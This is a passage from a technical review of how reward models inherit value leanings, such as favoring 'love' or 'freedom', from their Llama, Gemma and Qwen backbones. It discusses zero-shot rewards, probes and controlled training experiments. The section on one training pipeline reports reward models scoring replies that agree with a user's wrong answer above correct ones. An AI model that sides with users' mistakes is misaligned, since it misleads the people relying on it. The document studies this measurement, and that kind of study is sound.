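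For the question about the greatest thing, the search found short answers made up of "LIFE" or "LOVE" and formatting marks, which scored 9.4 and 9.0, compared with about 4.6 for the best single token. A longer answer to a similar question contained the phrase "authentic Love" in a string of mostly ungrammatical praise. In 2026, Christian and colleagues cited these searches as preliminary evidence that the one-token findings extend to longer answers. But the published results come from only one reward model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They suggest that its high scores for "love" extend beyond single words, but can't show whether Llama and Gemma models still differ on longer answers.

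Another test from 2025 ran all ten models on about 7,500 names of things, people and concepts from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two items they rank higher. The names, which average two words, were answers to a prompt for the greatest "single thing, person, or concept" ever. "Unconditional love" came first in five models, at least three of which have a Llama backbone. "Compassion" and "Imagination" each came first in one of the large Gemma models, and "Sports bra" came first in Ray2333's larger Llama model.

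The average τ between two models was 0.55, meaning they ordered about 78% of item pairs the same way. Christian and colleagues did not analyze these rankings by backbone. The top items alone show no contrast between love and freedom, but a relative difference like the one found in 2026 could exist further down the lists.

### Whose opinions reward models reflect

Survey questions come closer than single words to what people usually mean by values. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used them to compare seven reward models with the opinions of different social groups. One of its data sets contains 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, with answers from people in 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income, religion and political party.

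For each question, the reward model scores every answer option. A softmax function converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Elle compared these shares with how often each group chose each option. The resulting measure of agreement runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two distributions are identical.

The level of agreement depended mainly on the reward model. On a second data set, built from people's conversations with chatbots, overall agreement with respondents ranged from 0.73 for a model called Beaver to 0.93 for one built on Pythia, an open language model. But the order of the groups by agreement was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between two models' rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was higher among income groups (0.91) and lower among ethnic groups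 (0.30). On average, agreement was highest with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

These findings don't show whether the differences come from the backbone, because the seven models also differ in developer, data and training method, and the main analysis doesn't separate these factors. Two models can have different levels of agreement with a group even if they rank the answers the same way, because the level depends on how widely a model's scores are spread. If the scores are all close together, the softmax gives every option a nearly equal share, and the model's measured agreement will be high with any group whose opinions are evenly divided.

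The shared order of the groups could come from similar preference data or from leanings common to all the backbones, which comparing backbones can't detect.

The closest thing to a backbone comparison in this study is among three models from one developer, OpenAssistant. Two are built on Pythia and one on DeBERTa, an older type of language model. The study tested them on questions about social stereotypes, each with a stereotyped answer, an unstereotyped one and "unknown". The Pythia models tended to score "unknown" highest, while the DeBERTa model tended to favor the stereotyped answer. This difference is consistent with an effect of the backbone, but the DeBERTa model was also among the weakest on the test, so poorer comprehension of the questions may have contributed.

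### One training pipeline, newer backbones

Skywork-Reward-V2, a later family of reward models, allows a cleaner comparison because Skywork trained it with one pipeline on several backbones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models, one with a Llama 3.1 backbone and two with backbones from Alibaba's newer Qwen3 series. They also tested a reward model from the research institute AllenAI that has a Llama 3.1 backbone of the same size but was trained differently. With these models, we can compare the effect of changing the backbone with the effect of changing the training.

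In the first test, a user asks a question and suggests an incorrect answer. The test measured how often a reward model scored a reply that agrees with the user above one that disagrees. Fein and colleagues counted only questions that the model got right when the user made no suggestion.

The second test measured calibration. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to an answer and recorded which version scored best. They then calculated how strongly the favored confidence level correlated with whether the model had identified the correct answer. A good reward model should favor high confidence only when the answer is right, which would give a high correlation.

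The third test, on length, required the reward model to score a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one. The correct solution was either about as long as the incorrect one or padded to almost three times its length. If length had no influence, accuracy would be the same in both cases.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user | Confidence correlation | Accuracy, normal length | Accuracy, padded |
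|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 0.35 | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 0.18 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 0.07 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 0.27 | 81.2% | 56.2% |

Training affected how often the reward models sided with wrong users more than the backbone did. The two Skywork models with 8 billion parameters, which have different backbones, differed by 7 percentage points, while the two Llama models, which were trained differently, differed by 27. Size also mattered, with a difference of 19 points between the two Qwen models. Neither backbone made its 8-billion-parameter Skywork model more deferential in general. On mathematics, the Llama model sided with the wrong user 51% of the time and the Qwen model 25%, but on a set of factual questions with plausible wrong answers, the figures were 12% and 20%.

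All four models penalized padding, which Fein and colleagues attribute to developers' efforts to remove an older bias towards long answers. Padding lowered accuracy by 7.5 points for the Skywork Llama model, 13.9 for the larger Qwen model and 25 for the AllenAI model. Again, the two models with the same backbone differed more than the two with the same training pipeline.

Calibration is the exception. Both Llama models had higher correlations than both Qwen models, even though different developers trained the two Llama models. The backbone may affect how a reward model treats expressions of confidence, but with only two models from each family, the pattern could be a coincidence.

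Each Skywork model also comes from a single training run, and the study's error margins reflect only the choice of test questions. Chance differences between runs could explain a gap of a few points between two backbones.

The Skywork comparison covers Qwen3, a newer backbone than those in the agency and communion study, but it looks at different traits. The agency and communion results for released reward models are for Llama 3 and Gemma 2, both from 2024. Christian and colleagues used the slightly newer Qwen2.5 only in reward models they trained themselves.

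## What language models prefer before any preference training

If released reward models inherit the contrast between agency and communion from their backbones, that contrast should already appear in Llama and Gemma language models that have not been trained on preference labels.

A zero-shot reward, meaning one that needs no preference training, has to come from the layer that predicts words, because pretraining has already trained that layer. A newly attached reward head won't reveal the language model's preferences. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* that the head starts with random weights. Before training, the gap w · d between two answers' scores is therefore as likely to be positive as negative, and a different random seed can reverse it.

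### Reading a preference from word probabilities

The simplest zero-shot reward is the log-likelihood of the answer, with the sensitivity to length and exact wording described earlier.

Another approach is to ask the backbone for a verdict. Besides the "Yes" probability for a single answer, the reward can come from a prompt that shows two answers, A and B, and asks which is better. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, score an answer y by comparing it with a reference answer that the model writes itself:

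r(x, y) = ½ [ P("A" | y first, reference second) + P("B" | reference first, y second) ]

The formula averages over both orders because the position of an answer can matter more than its content. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) describes an extreme example in which a small network was trained to compare two replies using a frozen language model's hidden states. The network picked the reply people preferred 94.9% of the time when that reply always came first, and 19.2% of the time when it came second.

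The log-ratio between two language models, derived earlier, is also a zero-shot reward, but it shows only how one model differs from the other.

### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that every language model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function, which they call the endogenous reward. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behavior, assuming the behavior is close to optimal. Here the experts are the people who wrote the training text, and each action is the choice of a token.

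The method estimates a function Q(s, a), the long-run value of writing token a after text s. It assumes that the expert chooses tokens with probability proportional to exp(Q), so higher-valued tokens are more likely but none is certain. It then picks the Q that makes the training text most probable. Next-token training solves the same problem, because the model's final layer gives each token a number f(s, a), called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(f). The logits can therefore serve as Q.

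Let V(s) be the logarithm of the sum of exp(f(s, a)) over all tokens. The reward for one token is then

r(s, a) = f(s, a) − V(s′) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

where π is the language model and s′ is the text with a added. Adding up these rewards over a whole answer cancels every V except those at the two ends. Li and colleagues fix the value after the last token, which leaves

r(x, y) = log π(y | x) + V(x)

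V(x) is the same for all answers to a prompt, so the endogenous reward ranks complete answers exactly as log-likelihood does. The theory adds a reason to treat log-likelihood as a reward.

That reason depends on two assumptions, which the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out. The first is that each choice of token leads to exactly one next state, which is trivially true of writing. The second is that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations, which is doubtful for web text, with its errors, spam and insults. Li and colleagues note that answers that occur often in the training data will tend to get higher rewards.

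For answers of H tokens, the preference probabilities computed from the endogenous reward provably differ from the true ones by at most Hε/2, where ε is the largest difference between the model's and the expert's log-probabilities for any token in any context. For 100 tokens, the limit is 50ε. Since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, this limit is informative only if the model's probability for every token is within about 2% of the expert's.

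The score that Li and colleagues tested differs from the one in the theory. On their main benchmark, they multiplied each token's reward by a weight that shrinks by 7% per token until it reaches 0.03, at about the 50th token, so the start of the answer counts most. The unequal weights also stop the V terms from cancelling, which is a problem because next-token training doesn't determine V. Adding the same number to every logit at one position changes V there but not the probabilities.

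Suppose an answer has two tokens with log-probabilities of −1 and −2, and V is 5 after the prompt, 7 after the first token and 0 at the end. The token rewards are −3 and 5, which add up to 2. If V after the first token were 17, the rewards would be −13 and 15, which still add up to 2. But if the second token's reward is multiplied by 0.93, the total is 1.65 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. The tested score therefore depends partly on the value of V partway through the answer, which the theory does not determine.

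### Accuracy without preference training

Li and colleagues tested their score on RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs, and compared it with three kinds of judgment from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy in percent and also includes a trained reward model. In the "hard" pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

| Method | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Overall |
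|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Skywork reward model, Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Verdict on one answer, yes or no | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Verdict on a pair | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| Mark from 1 to 10 | 42.7 | 29.8 | 15.5 | 75.5 | 57.7 | 44.2 |

The endogenous reward matched the trained reward model overall because it did better on chat. Its overall lead of 0.1 points is not meaningful, since its four subject scores average 71.5, not 70.2. The table also shows that a backbone has no single set of preferences. The yes-or-no verdict and the endogenous reward came from the same weights, but the verdict was more accurate on hard pairs and much less accurate on chat.

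Instructions can change the ranking even more. Li and colleagues scored answer pairs from a data set in which people in different fields have different preferences. The endogenous reward agreed with the academic labels on 76.9% of pairs when the prompt described academic preferences, but on only 30.4% when the prompt described the preferences of people in entertainment.

Alibaba had already tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preference data, so these results don't show what pretraining alone provides. Some of the model's judgment may come from earlier raters.

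Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) started from purely pretrained Llama 3 models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. When asked directly to judge truthfulness, mathematical correctness and the helpfulness of answers, these models often did no better than chance, even with a carefully optimized prompt.

The researchers then had each model label the training examples itself. Their algorithm starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises labels one at a time. It favors sets of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, and it penalizes contradictions, such as labeling A better than B and B better than A. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the resulting labels.

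This worked as well as training on the correct labels for truthfulness and mathematics, and better than training on crowd workers' labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Noise in the workers' labels may explain part of that advantage, because each training pair had one worker's label while the test labels were majority votes of four people. Still, a pretrained model can evidently represent a good deal about quality even when it gives poor verdicts.

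Wen and colleagues also built a case in which the method had to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but did not give the model this definition. The self-generated labels did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. The method can recover only standards that the backbone already represents prominently. The method also removes a check on inherited bias, since the backbone provides both the features and the labels.

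The approach also works at a larger scale. Wen and colleagues labelled 5,000 pairs with a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with a reward model based on human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

### Scorers with little training

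Another way to estimate how much judgment a backbone contains is to freeze it and train only a small scorer on its hidden states. Yang and colleagues, who released the Ray2333 reward models, trained a nonlinear head this way on an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and compared the result with ordinary training of the whole model.

| Test set | Frozen, 40,000 pairs | Full, 40,000 pairs | Frozen, 400,000 pairs | Full, 400,000 pairs |
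|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the training source | 63.9% | 68.8% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| HHH-Alignment | 68.6% | 70.3% | 66.4% | 73.4% |
| MT-Bench | 68.2% | 69.1% | 69.5% | 71.2% |

Ten times as much data improved the fully trained model on all three sets but barely changed the frozen model's performance. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretrained features alone are not enough. Even with only those features, however, the frozen model trained on 400,000 pairs achieved 62% of the full model's gain over chance on familiar data and 92% on MT-Bench.

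Kirin obtained similar accuracy with Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs its layers four times for each token. On conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set, a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on hidden states) picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of pairs, and a small nonlinear network in 64.9%. Always choosing the longer reply was correct in 51.8%. The two classifiers' accuracies replace the 84.5% and 95.2% reported in the first version of the work. That version had the bias towards the first reply, and Kirin had also tested its probes on data derived from their own training pairs.

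Correctness seems easier to predict from a language model's internal states than human preference is. In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) trained a small classifier on the internal states of Huginn-3.5B to predict whether its answers would be right. A randomly chosen correct attempt scored above a randomly chosen incorrect one close to 100% of the time on school mathematics and about 80% of the time on programming. The classifier may have done well partly by recognizing easy problems.

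*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained linear heads on frozen models of images and text and found that the signals a head extracts depend on the depth of the layer, so a weak result from the last layer doesn't prove that the backbone lacks the information. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) also fits linear probes to a frozen backbone, but it trains the backbone on preference pairs first, so the probes' accuracy can't measure what the backbone encoded before that training.

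All these scorers, except those that label their own data, are limited evidence about bias. They show which distinctions a backbone represents, but the labels determine which side of a distinction scores higher. A probe that separates warm answers from cold ones would work equally well whether the backbone assigns warm answers high or low probability.

Reward models can also learn from few examples if they write out their judgments. In *GFRIEND*, Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) selected 3,000 pairs from Skywork's set of about 80,000 and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write several reasoned judgments of each. They then trained the model to favor the judgments that matched the label. They report results comparable to training on large data sets. The method gives the most weight to contrasts between right and wrong judgments that the model wrote with low perplexity. The backbone's own confidence therefore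 affects how much it learns from each label, so its leanings can also enter the reward model through this weighting.

Some researchers instead add a stage of training without labels. Wang and colleagues first trained a Llama model to write two different answers to each prompt, then trained it to choose between answers. They argue that ordinary pretraining doesn't teach a model enough about how answers correspond to prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their reward model scored 11.0 points higher on RewardBench than a standard one with a reward head, and 5.1 points higher than one trained to give verdicts without the extra stage.

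The 5.9-point difference between these two figures is the gain from using the word-predicting layer instead of a new head with the same labels. The other 5.1 points can't all come from the unlabelled answers, because Wang and colleagues also softened the preference labels during training and found this critical. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different unlabelled task, telling apart the outputs of different policies, before fine-tuning on human rankings.

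### Agency and communion in the backbones

In 2026, Christian and colleagues used the word probabilities of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B to test whether each backbone leans towards freedom or love, which these accuracy figures do not measure. They used the same 54 prompts as for the released reward models and the 82 lowercase nouns from the Big Two dictionary that are single tokens in both vocabularies. They ranked the words by log-probability instead of reward.

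The instruction-tuned models and their pretrained versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal on prompts about the worst thing.

An analysis of variance found a highly significant three-way interaction between model, word type and kind of prompt, both for the instruction-tuned models (F(1, 208) = 58.3) and for the pretrained ones (F(1, 208) = 43.2). The interaction accounts for about 22% and 17%, respectively, of the variance left over by the other effects. The 208 degrees of freedom come from combining 54 prompts with two word types and two models, so this test too shows only that the models differ consistently across similar prompts.

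The lowercase nouns are also unlikely answers. Instruction-tuned models usually begin a one-word answer with a capital letter, so the first token is often "Love" but rarely "love". Ranking these nouns compares the models mostly on words they would seldom produce.

### The mixture-weighted log-ratio

Christian and colleagues compared the models on every shared token using the log-ratio of their probabilities. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the raw log-ratio is log q − log p. By the formula derived earlier, this is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, up to scale and a constant.

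The raw ratio fails in practice because most tokens have tiny probabilities. Suppose p is one in a trillion for some fragment of code and q is one in a billion. The log-ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever give this answer. If p is 0.05 and q is 0.5 for "Freedom", the log-ratio is only 2.3. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply it by the average of the two probabilities:

MWLR = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

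This is the mixture-weighted log-ratio. In the example, it is 0.63 for "Freedom" and about 0.000000003 for the code fragment. After weighting, the result is no longer the reward from the theory, and training Gemma on it would not produce Llama. It is better understood as an index of the differences that show up in the models' answers.

To check that the index detects a change in values, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer questions about the best thing with one of ten authority-related words, such as "respect", "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then used eight candidate measures to compare the fine-tuned model with the original on nine held-out prompts.

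Four of the measures, including the mixture-weighted log-ratio, placed all ten words in the top ten when the prompt used the chat format from training. Without that format, the mixture-weighted log-ratio tied for best with a version weighted only by the altered model's probability. Christian and colleagues chose the mixture because it makes the ranking reverse exactly when the two models are swapped. Only words from the altered authority list received scores other than zero. But the check doesn't show how well the measure detects subtle differences, because the alteration was drastic enough that the model answered every test prompt with one of the ten words.

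Of the roughly 85,500 tokens shared by the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, "Freedom" had the highest index score for the question about the greatest thing ever. "Love" had the second lowest, above only the two asterisks that begin bold text in Markdown, a formatting language. The table shows how this changes with larger Gemma models. Positive scores mean that the token is more typical of Llama.

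| Llama 3.2 3B compared with | "Freedom" | "Love" | Bold marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.504 | −0.386 | −0.506 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.830 | −0.620 | −0.007 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.294 | −0.644 | −0.001 |

One-token probabilities can miss the content of a model's answer. If a model begins with the bold marker, the first token shows how it formats the answer but not which word it would have put in bold. Some high-scoring tokens on the Llama side, including "That", "Un" and "Cur", have a similar problem because they are the beginnings of longer answers. Formatting can't explain the whole contrast, however, because the marker almost disappears with the larger Gemma models while "Freedom" and "Love" stay at the extremes.

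Christian and colleagues extended the comparison to all 21 pairs of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion parameters) and an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion). "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and "Love" was always among the bottom two tokens. This held whichever model was larger, so size alone can't explain the result, though it might explain the difference among the released reward models. But the 21 pairs involve only ten models and one question.

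The gap between the two words grew with the size of the Gemma model in every case, and with the size of the Llama model with one exception. Larger models may concentrate their probability on a single favorite answer, which would widen the gap even if the favorites stayed the same, so the trend need not mean that larger models have stronger values. For example, suppose Llama gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.4 and Gemma gives it 0.04, which makes the index 0.51. If a larger Gemma model gives it 0.0004, the index rises to 1.38, although the difference in probability only grows from 0.36 to 0.40.

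### From word probabilities to reward scores

The match between the backbones' probabilities and the reward models' scores makes inheritance plausible, and because pretrained models already have the leaning, it can arise before any rater is involved. But the match doesn't establish that the probabilities cause the scores. Nothing copies the backbone's word probabilities into the new reward head. The backbone computes the probability of "freedom" from its hidden state at the end of the question, before the word appears, while the reward head uses the hidden state after the backbone has processed the word.

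A pretrained model's predictions and the scores of a reward model built from it could agree because both depend on the same learned associations. If the pretraining text often praises freedom, the model may learn to predict "freedom" as the answer to a question about what is good, and also to represent that answer much like other good answers. Preference labels that favor good answers in general would then raise the reward model's score for "freedom" too.

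A direct test would be to train one reward model from the original Gemma and another from the Gemma model altered to favor authority, using the same preference pairs, and compare their scores for "obedience" and "hierarchy". If the reward model trained from the altered Gemma scored these words higher, that would show that changing what a language model is likely to write can change what a reward model built on it rewards.

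## Training on the same preferences from different backbones

In 2026, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B IT on identical labels to test directly whether the backbone causes the contrast between agency and communion. Neither the released reward models nor the backbones' word probabilities are enough to establish causation.

### The training runs

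All the runs used the Bradley-Terry loss, two passes over the data, 16 preference pairs per step and a learning rate of 0.00001. They also used LoRA, whose small add-on matrices correct the backbone's weights. With the settings in this experiment, a weight matrix W becomes

W′ = W + 2BA

where B and A are thin matrices whose product has rank at most 32. The correction can therefore change what W does along at most 32 independent directions, while W itself may have thousands.

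Christian and colleagues trained five reward models per backbone, using labels from two sources that don't overlap. One model used version 0.2 of Skywork's preference set, which has about 77,000 pairs. The other four used subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, which has about 850,000.

The researchers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and used each one to score every token as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared how the Llama and Gemma models ranked agency and communion words, using only the words that are single tokens in both vocabularies.

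### The course of the gap

In the Skywork runs, the Llama model ranked agency words higher than the Gemma model did, and communion words lower. The labels and settings were the same, so this difference meets the definition of an inherited bias, unless it arose by chance in these runs.

The gap was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the first four. It levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. A full run made two passes over the data in 9,578 steps, so the gap levelled off during the first pass, and the second did little to narrow it. If the learning rate fell during the run, as it usually does, smaller updates may have contributed to the plateau.

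The first checkpoint came after 16,000 comparisons, so it doesn't show the untrained reward models. The gap at that checkpoint must have come from those comparisons or, by chance, from the random head. If it came from the comparisons, preference training first created the gap, as in the earlier illustration with two backbones, and later reduced it.

Christian and colleagues also looked at which agency and communion words changed rank most between the first and last checkpoints. In the Gemma model, "choice" rose, while "neighbors", "teachers" and "volunteers" fell. In the Llama model, "compromises", "marriages" and "families" rose, while "accuracy" and "decision" fell. The two models thus moved towards each other. Part of this pattern may arise only because a word that starts near the bottom of a ranking has more room to rise than to fall.

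The ranking of the whole vocabulary kept changing after the gap levelled off. At step 4,000, its correlation with the final ranking (Kendall's τ) was about 0.75 for the Llama model and 0.85 for the Gemma model, so roughly 12% and 7% of token pairs were not yet in their final order.

The highest-scoring tokens show a less clear pattern than the averages. The table lists the top five at the first and last checkpoints, with duplicates merged. It also includes a third backbone, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, that Christian and colleagues trained in the same way.

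| Backbone | Top tokens at step 1,000 | Top tokens at step 9,578 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | "sonder", "Starlight", "starlight", "Stardust" | "Wonder", "sonder", "Possibility" |
| Llama | "imagination", "curiosity", "Unlimited", "unlimited", "satisfying" | "groot", "LOVE", ".SUCCESS", "LIFE", "imagination" |
| Qwen | "Instruction", "Giving", "Learning", "Information", "Understanding" | "ERCHANTABILITY", "Create", "Learning", "help", "Creators" |

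"Freedom" doesn't appear in the table, and "love" appears only in the Llama model's list. So the controlled runs reproduce the average difference between the two word lists, but not the contrast between "love" and "freedom" at the very top.

### How much preference data it takes

At the end of training, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models depended little on the source of the labels and more on their number. Christian and colleagues conclude that at least about 100,000 pairs appear necessary to mitigate the difference, which is more than the whole Skywork set contains.

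The finding about the data source is based on one comparison. The Skywork dataset has 77,000 pairs and no subset of Unified Feedback is that size, so the Skywork result can only be compared with the trend between the subsets of 53,000 and 106,000 pairs.

The effect of data quantity is hard to separate from the effect of training length. Every run made two passes over its data, so training grew from about 1,600 steps with 13,000 pairs to about 13,000 steps with 106,000. The gap could be smaller with more data because the labels were more varied or because training was longer. The Skywork run is evidence for variety, because its last 5,000 or so steps consisted mostly of repeated pairs and barely changed the gap. Training on 13,000 pairs for 13,000 steps would distinguish the two explanations.

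Christian and colleagues trained on at most an eighth of Unified Feedback, so their experiment doesn't show whether the gap between Llama and Gemma would vanish or level off again with all 850,000 pairs.

### The Qwen runs

The Qwen reward model preferred communion to agency even more strongly than the Gemma model did. During training on Skywork, its gap with the other models didn't narrow and, if anything, appeared to widen. The gap remained after training on 106,000 preference pairs from Unified Feedback. Model size can't explain the difference from the Llama model, since both backbones have about 3 billion parameters.

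A widening gap is compatible with the theory. If Qwen's representations of helpful answers and communion words overlap, each label favoring a helpful answer also raises the scores of communion words, so more such labels would increase the bias.

But the Qwen result is less certain than the one for Llama and Gemma, because Christian and colleagues tested neither Qwen's word probabilities nor any released reward models built on it. No evidence outside these runs shows that Qwen had the leaning before preference training.

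The published training curves use a single prompt, which asks for the greatest thing. With the released models, the ranking reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, which showed that the scores didn't just reflect a general preference for certain words. The curves lack this check. The Qwen model's top token at the end of training was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a word common in software licenses, which suggests that its scores may have little to do with the question.

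### Generalizable Reward Models

The other exception comes from the developer Ray2333, whose 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 3-billion-parameter Llama models showed the original contrast between "love" and "freedom". Christian and colleagues compared these two models with their own and found a striking gap in agency and communion even after training on more than 630,000 pairs.

Both are Generalizable Reward Models, the design by Yang and colleagues that keeps the backbone's word-predicting layer next to the new reward head. The two layers share the same hidden states, and training minimizes a combined loss:

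L = (1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text

L_reward is the Bradley-Terry loss, and α sets the weight of the text loss. In the version Yang and colleagues recommend, L_text falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer. The hidden states therefore have to remain useful for writing text while they adapt to scoring it. The aim was to stop a randomly initialized head from distorting the features the backbone had learned in pretraining.

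The method makes a reward model less dependent on the amount of preference data. With a Gemma backbone, Yang and colleagues' model scored 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, when trained on 400,000 pairs, and 78.7% when trained on 40,000. Ordinary training gave 73.4% with the larger set and 70.3% with the smaller one. A reward model that needs few labels presumably gets more of its judgment from the backbone, which fits Christian and colleagues' suspicion that this design also keeps more of the backbone's leanings.

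The two models also differ in their training data. Christian and colleagues describe them as trained on the same preference data, but this is true only of the last stage. According to Ray2333's model cards for the first stage, the Llama model's labels came from a collection called preference_700K, while the Gemma model used a different mixture that included safety data. Both models then went through ordinary preference training on Skywork's pairs, which the card for the finished Gemma model also describes.

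The gap between these models may therefore come partly from the labels. This also weakens the earlier comparison of "love" and "freedom", which used this pair as the best match among the released models. And because the last stage didn't include the text loss, its 77,000 pairs of ordinary training could have undone any protection the loss gave the backbone's features. To isolate the effect of the text loss, one would train the same two backbones on the same labels, once with α at zero and once with α above zero.

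### What other training runs would add

The controlled experiment is good evidence that the backbone can affect a reward model's values, but Christian and colleagues ran it under a narrow set of conditions.

The experiment used fixed random seeds, which make the results reproducible but don't show how much they would vary with other seeds. This is the largest gap in the design. The seed determines the order of the training pairs and the initial weights of the reward head. If every run with one backbone used the same seed, all five reward models started from the same random head, and repeating the experiment with different data wouldn't average out that head's effect. Llama and Gemma can't share an initial head even with the same seed, because their hidden states have different lengths.

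An accident of this kind would be equally likely to shift the result in either direction. It is unlikely to explain the contrast between Llama and Gemma, because that contrast matches the released models and the backbones' word probabilities. It could still explain part of the gap's size, and more of the Qwen result.

The missing test could follow *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, in which Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) study cognitive biases in language models. They fine-tuned each model three times on its original instruction data, changing only the seed. They then calculated the standard deviation of each bias score across the seeds and checked whether the average score, or the majority verdict, matched the original model's bias. In the reward-model experiment, the gap between backbones would have to be clearly larger than the spread between seeds.

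Repeating preference training with different seeds would still capture only part of the variation, since Eisenstein and colleagues traced some of it to the pretraining run. Outside researchers can't pretrain Llama or Gemma again with a new seed, but they can instead repeat the experiment with other models from each family. Christian and colleagues did all their own training on models with 2 or 3 billion parameters. Their comparison of word probabilities suggests that the contrast grows with model size, but it is unknown whether larger reward models also need more labels to overcome it.

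Full fine-tuning would show how much of the gap persists because of LoRA. The learning rate was also low for LoRA. When Christian and colleagues used LoRA to make a Gemma model favor authority, they set the rate 20 times higher. Light training leaves more of the backbone intact, so heavier training on the same labels might close more of the gap. It could also widen the gap if the labels strengthen the leaning, as they may have done with Qwen.

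Yang and colleagues updated all the weights when they trained a Generalizable Reward Model from Llama 3 8B, and the released model ranked "love" first instead of "freedom". Full fine-tuning may have caused this difference, but Llama 3 8B is also larger than the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and belongs to an earlier release, so its size or release could be the cause instead.

Training reward models from purely pretrained backbones would help separate the effects of pretraining from those of instruction tuning. This would require four groups of reward models, built from the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma. If the gap were equally large with the pretrained versions, pretraining alone would be enough to produce it. If it were much smaller, instruction tuning would account for most of the bias that the reward model inherits.

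### Value trade-offs in policies

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a concurrent study, varied the backbone, the preference data and the training method, but measured policies instead of reward models. The backbones were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The preference datasets were UltraFeedback, which emphasizes following instructions and telling the truth, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which emphasizes helpfulness and harmlessness. The study trained each backbone on each dataset twice, once with direct preference optimization and once with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model's scores, for a total of eight runs.

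The test describes a socially awkward situation. Someone has baked a cake, for example, and asks an expert how it tasted. The model learns the expert's true opinion, from one to five stars, and picks what the expert would say from eight options, such as a blunt judgment or the softer "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues then fitted a model from cognitive science, which treats each choice as a compromise between three goals:

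U = w_inf · U_inf + w_soc · U_soc + w_pre · U_pre

U_inf measures how well the remark conveys the true opinion, and U_soc measures how good it makes the listener feel. U_pre measures how well the remark gives the impression the speaker wants to give, of a certain balance between honesty and kindness. The probability of a remark increases exponentially with U, and the fitted weights show how much each goal counts.

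The Qwen policies gave more weight to information than the Llama policies did, and less to the impression they made, with both preference sets and both training methods. Training on UltraFeedback increased the weight on information for both backbones, while HH-RLHF increased the weight on the listener's feelings. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the preference set shifts the path determined by the backbone but doesn't make the two backbones' profiles converge.

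This resembles the result for reward models, and Christian and colleagues cite it as support, but it is weaker support than it seems. A policy is the backbone after some further training, so one would expect it to keep many of the backbone's tendencies. Reward modeling replaces the layer that produces those tendencies, so their persistence in a reward model is more surprising.

The PPO runs also can't be used to compare the influence of the labels with that of the backbone, because they all used the same reward model, ArmoRM, regardless of the preference set. The choice of set could affect only the prompts and a preliminary round of fine-tuning on the preferred answers. The four PPO policies did converge on one measure, the balance between information and kindness that the speaker wants to project. All four ended near 0.7, where 1 means only information. With direct preference optimization,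 the Qwen policies went almost to 1 while the Llama policies stayed more balanced. The shared reward model may have made the PPO policies converge.

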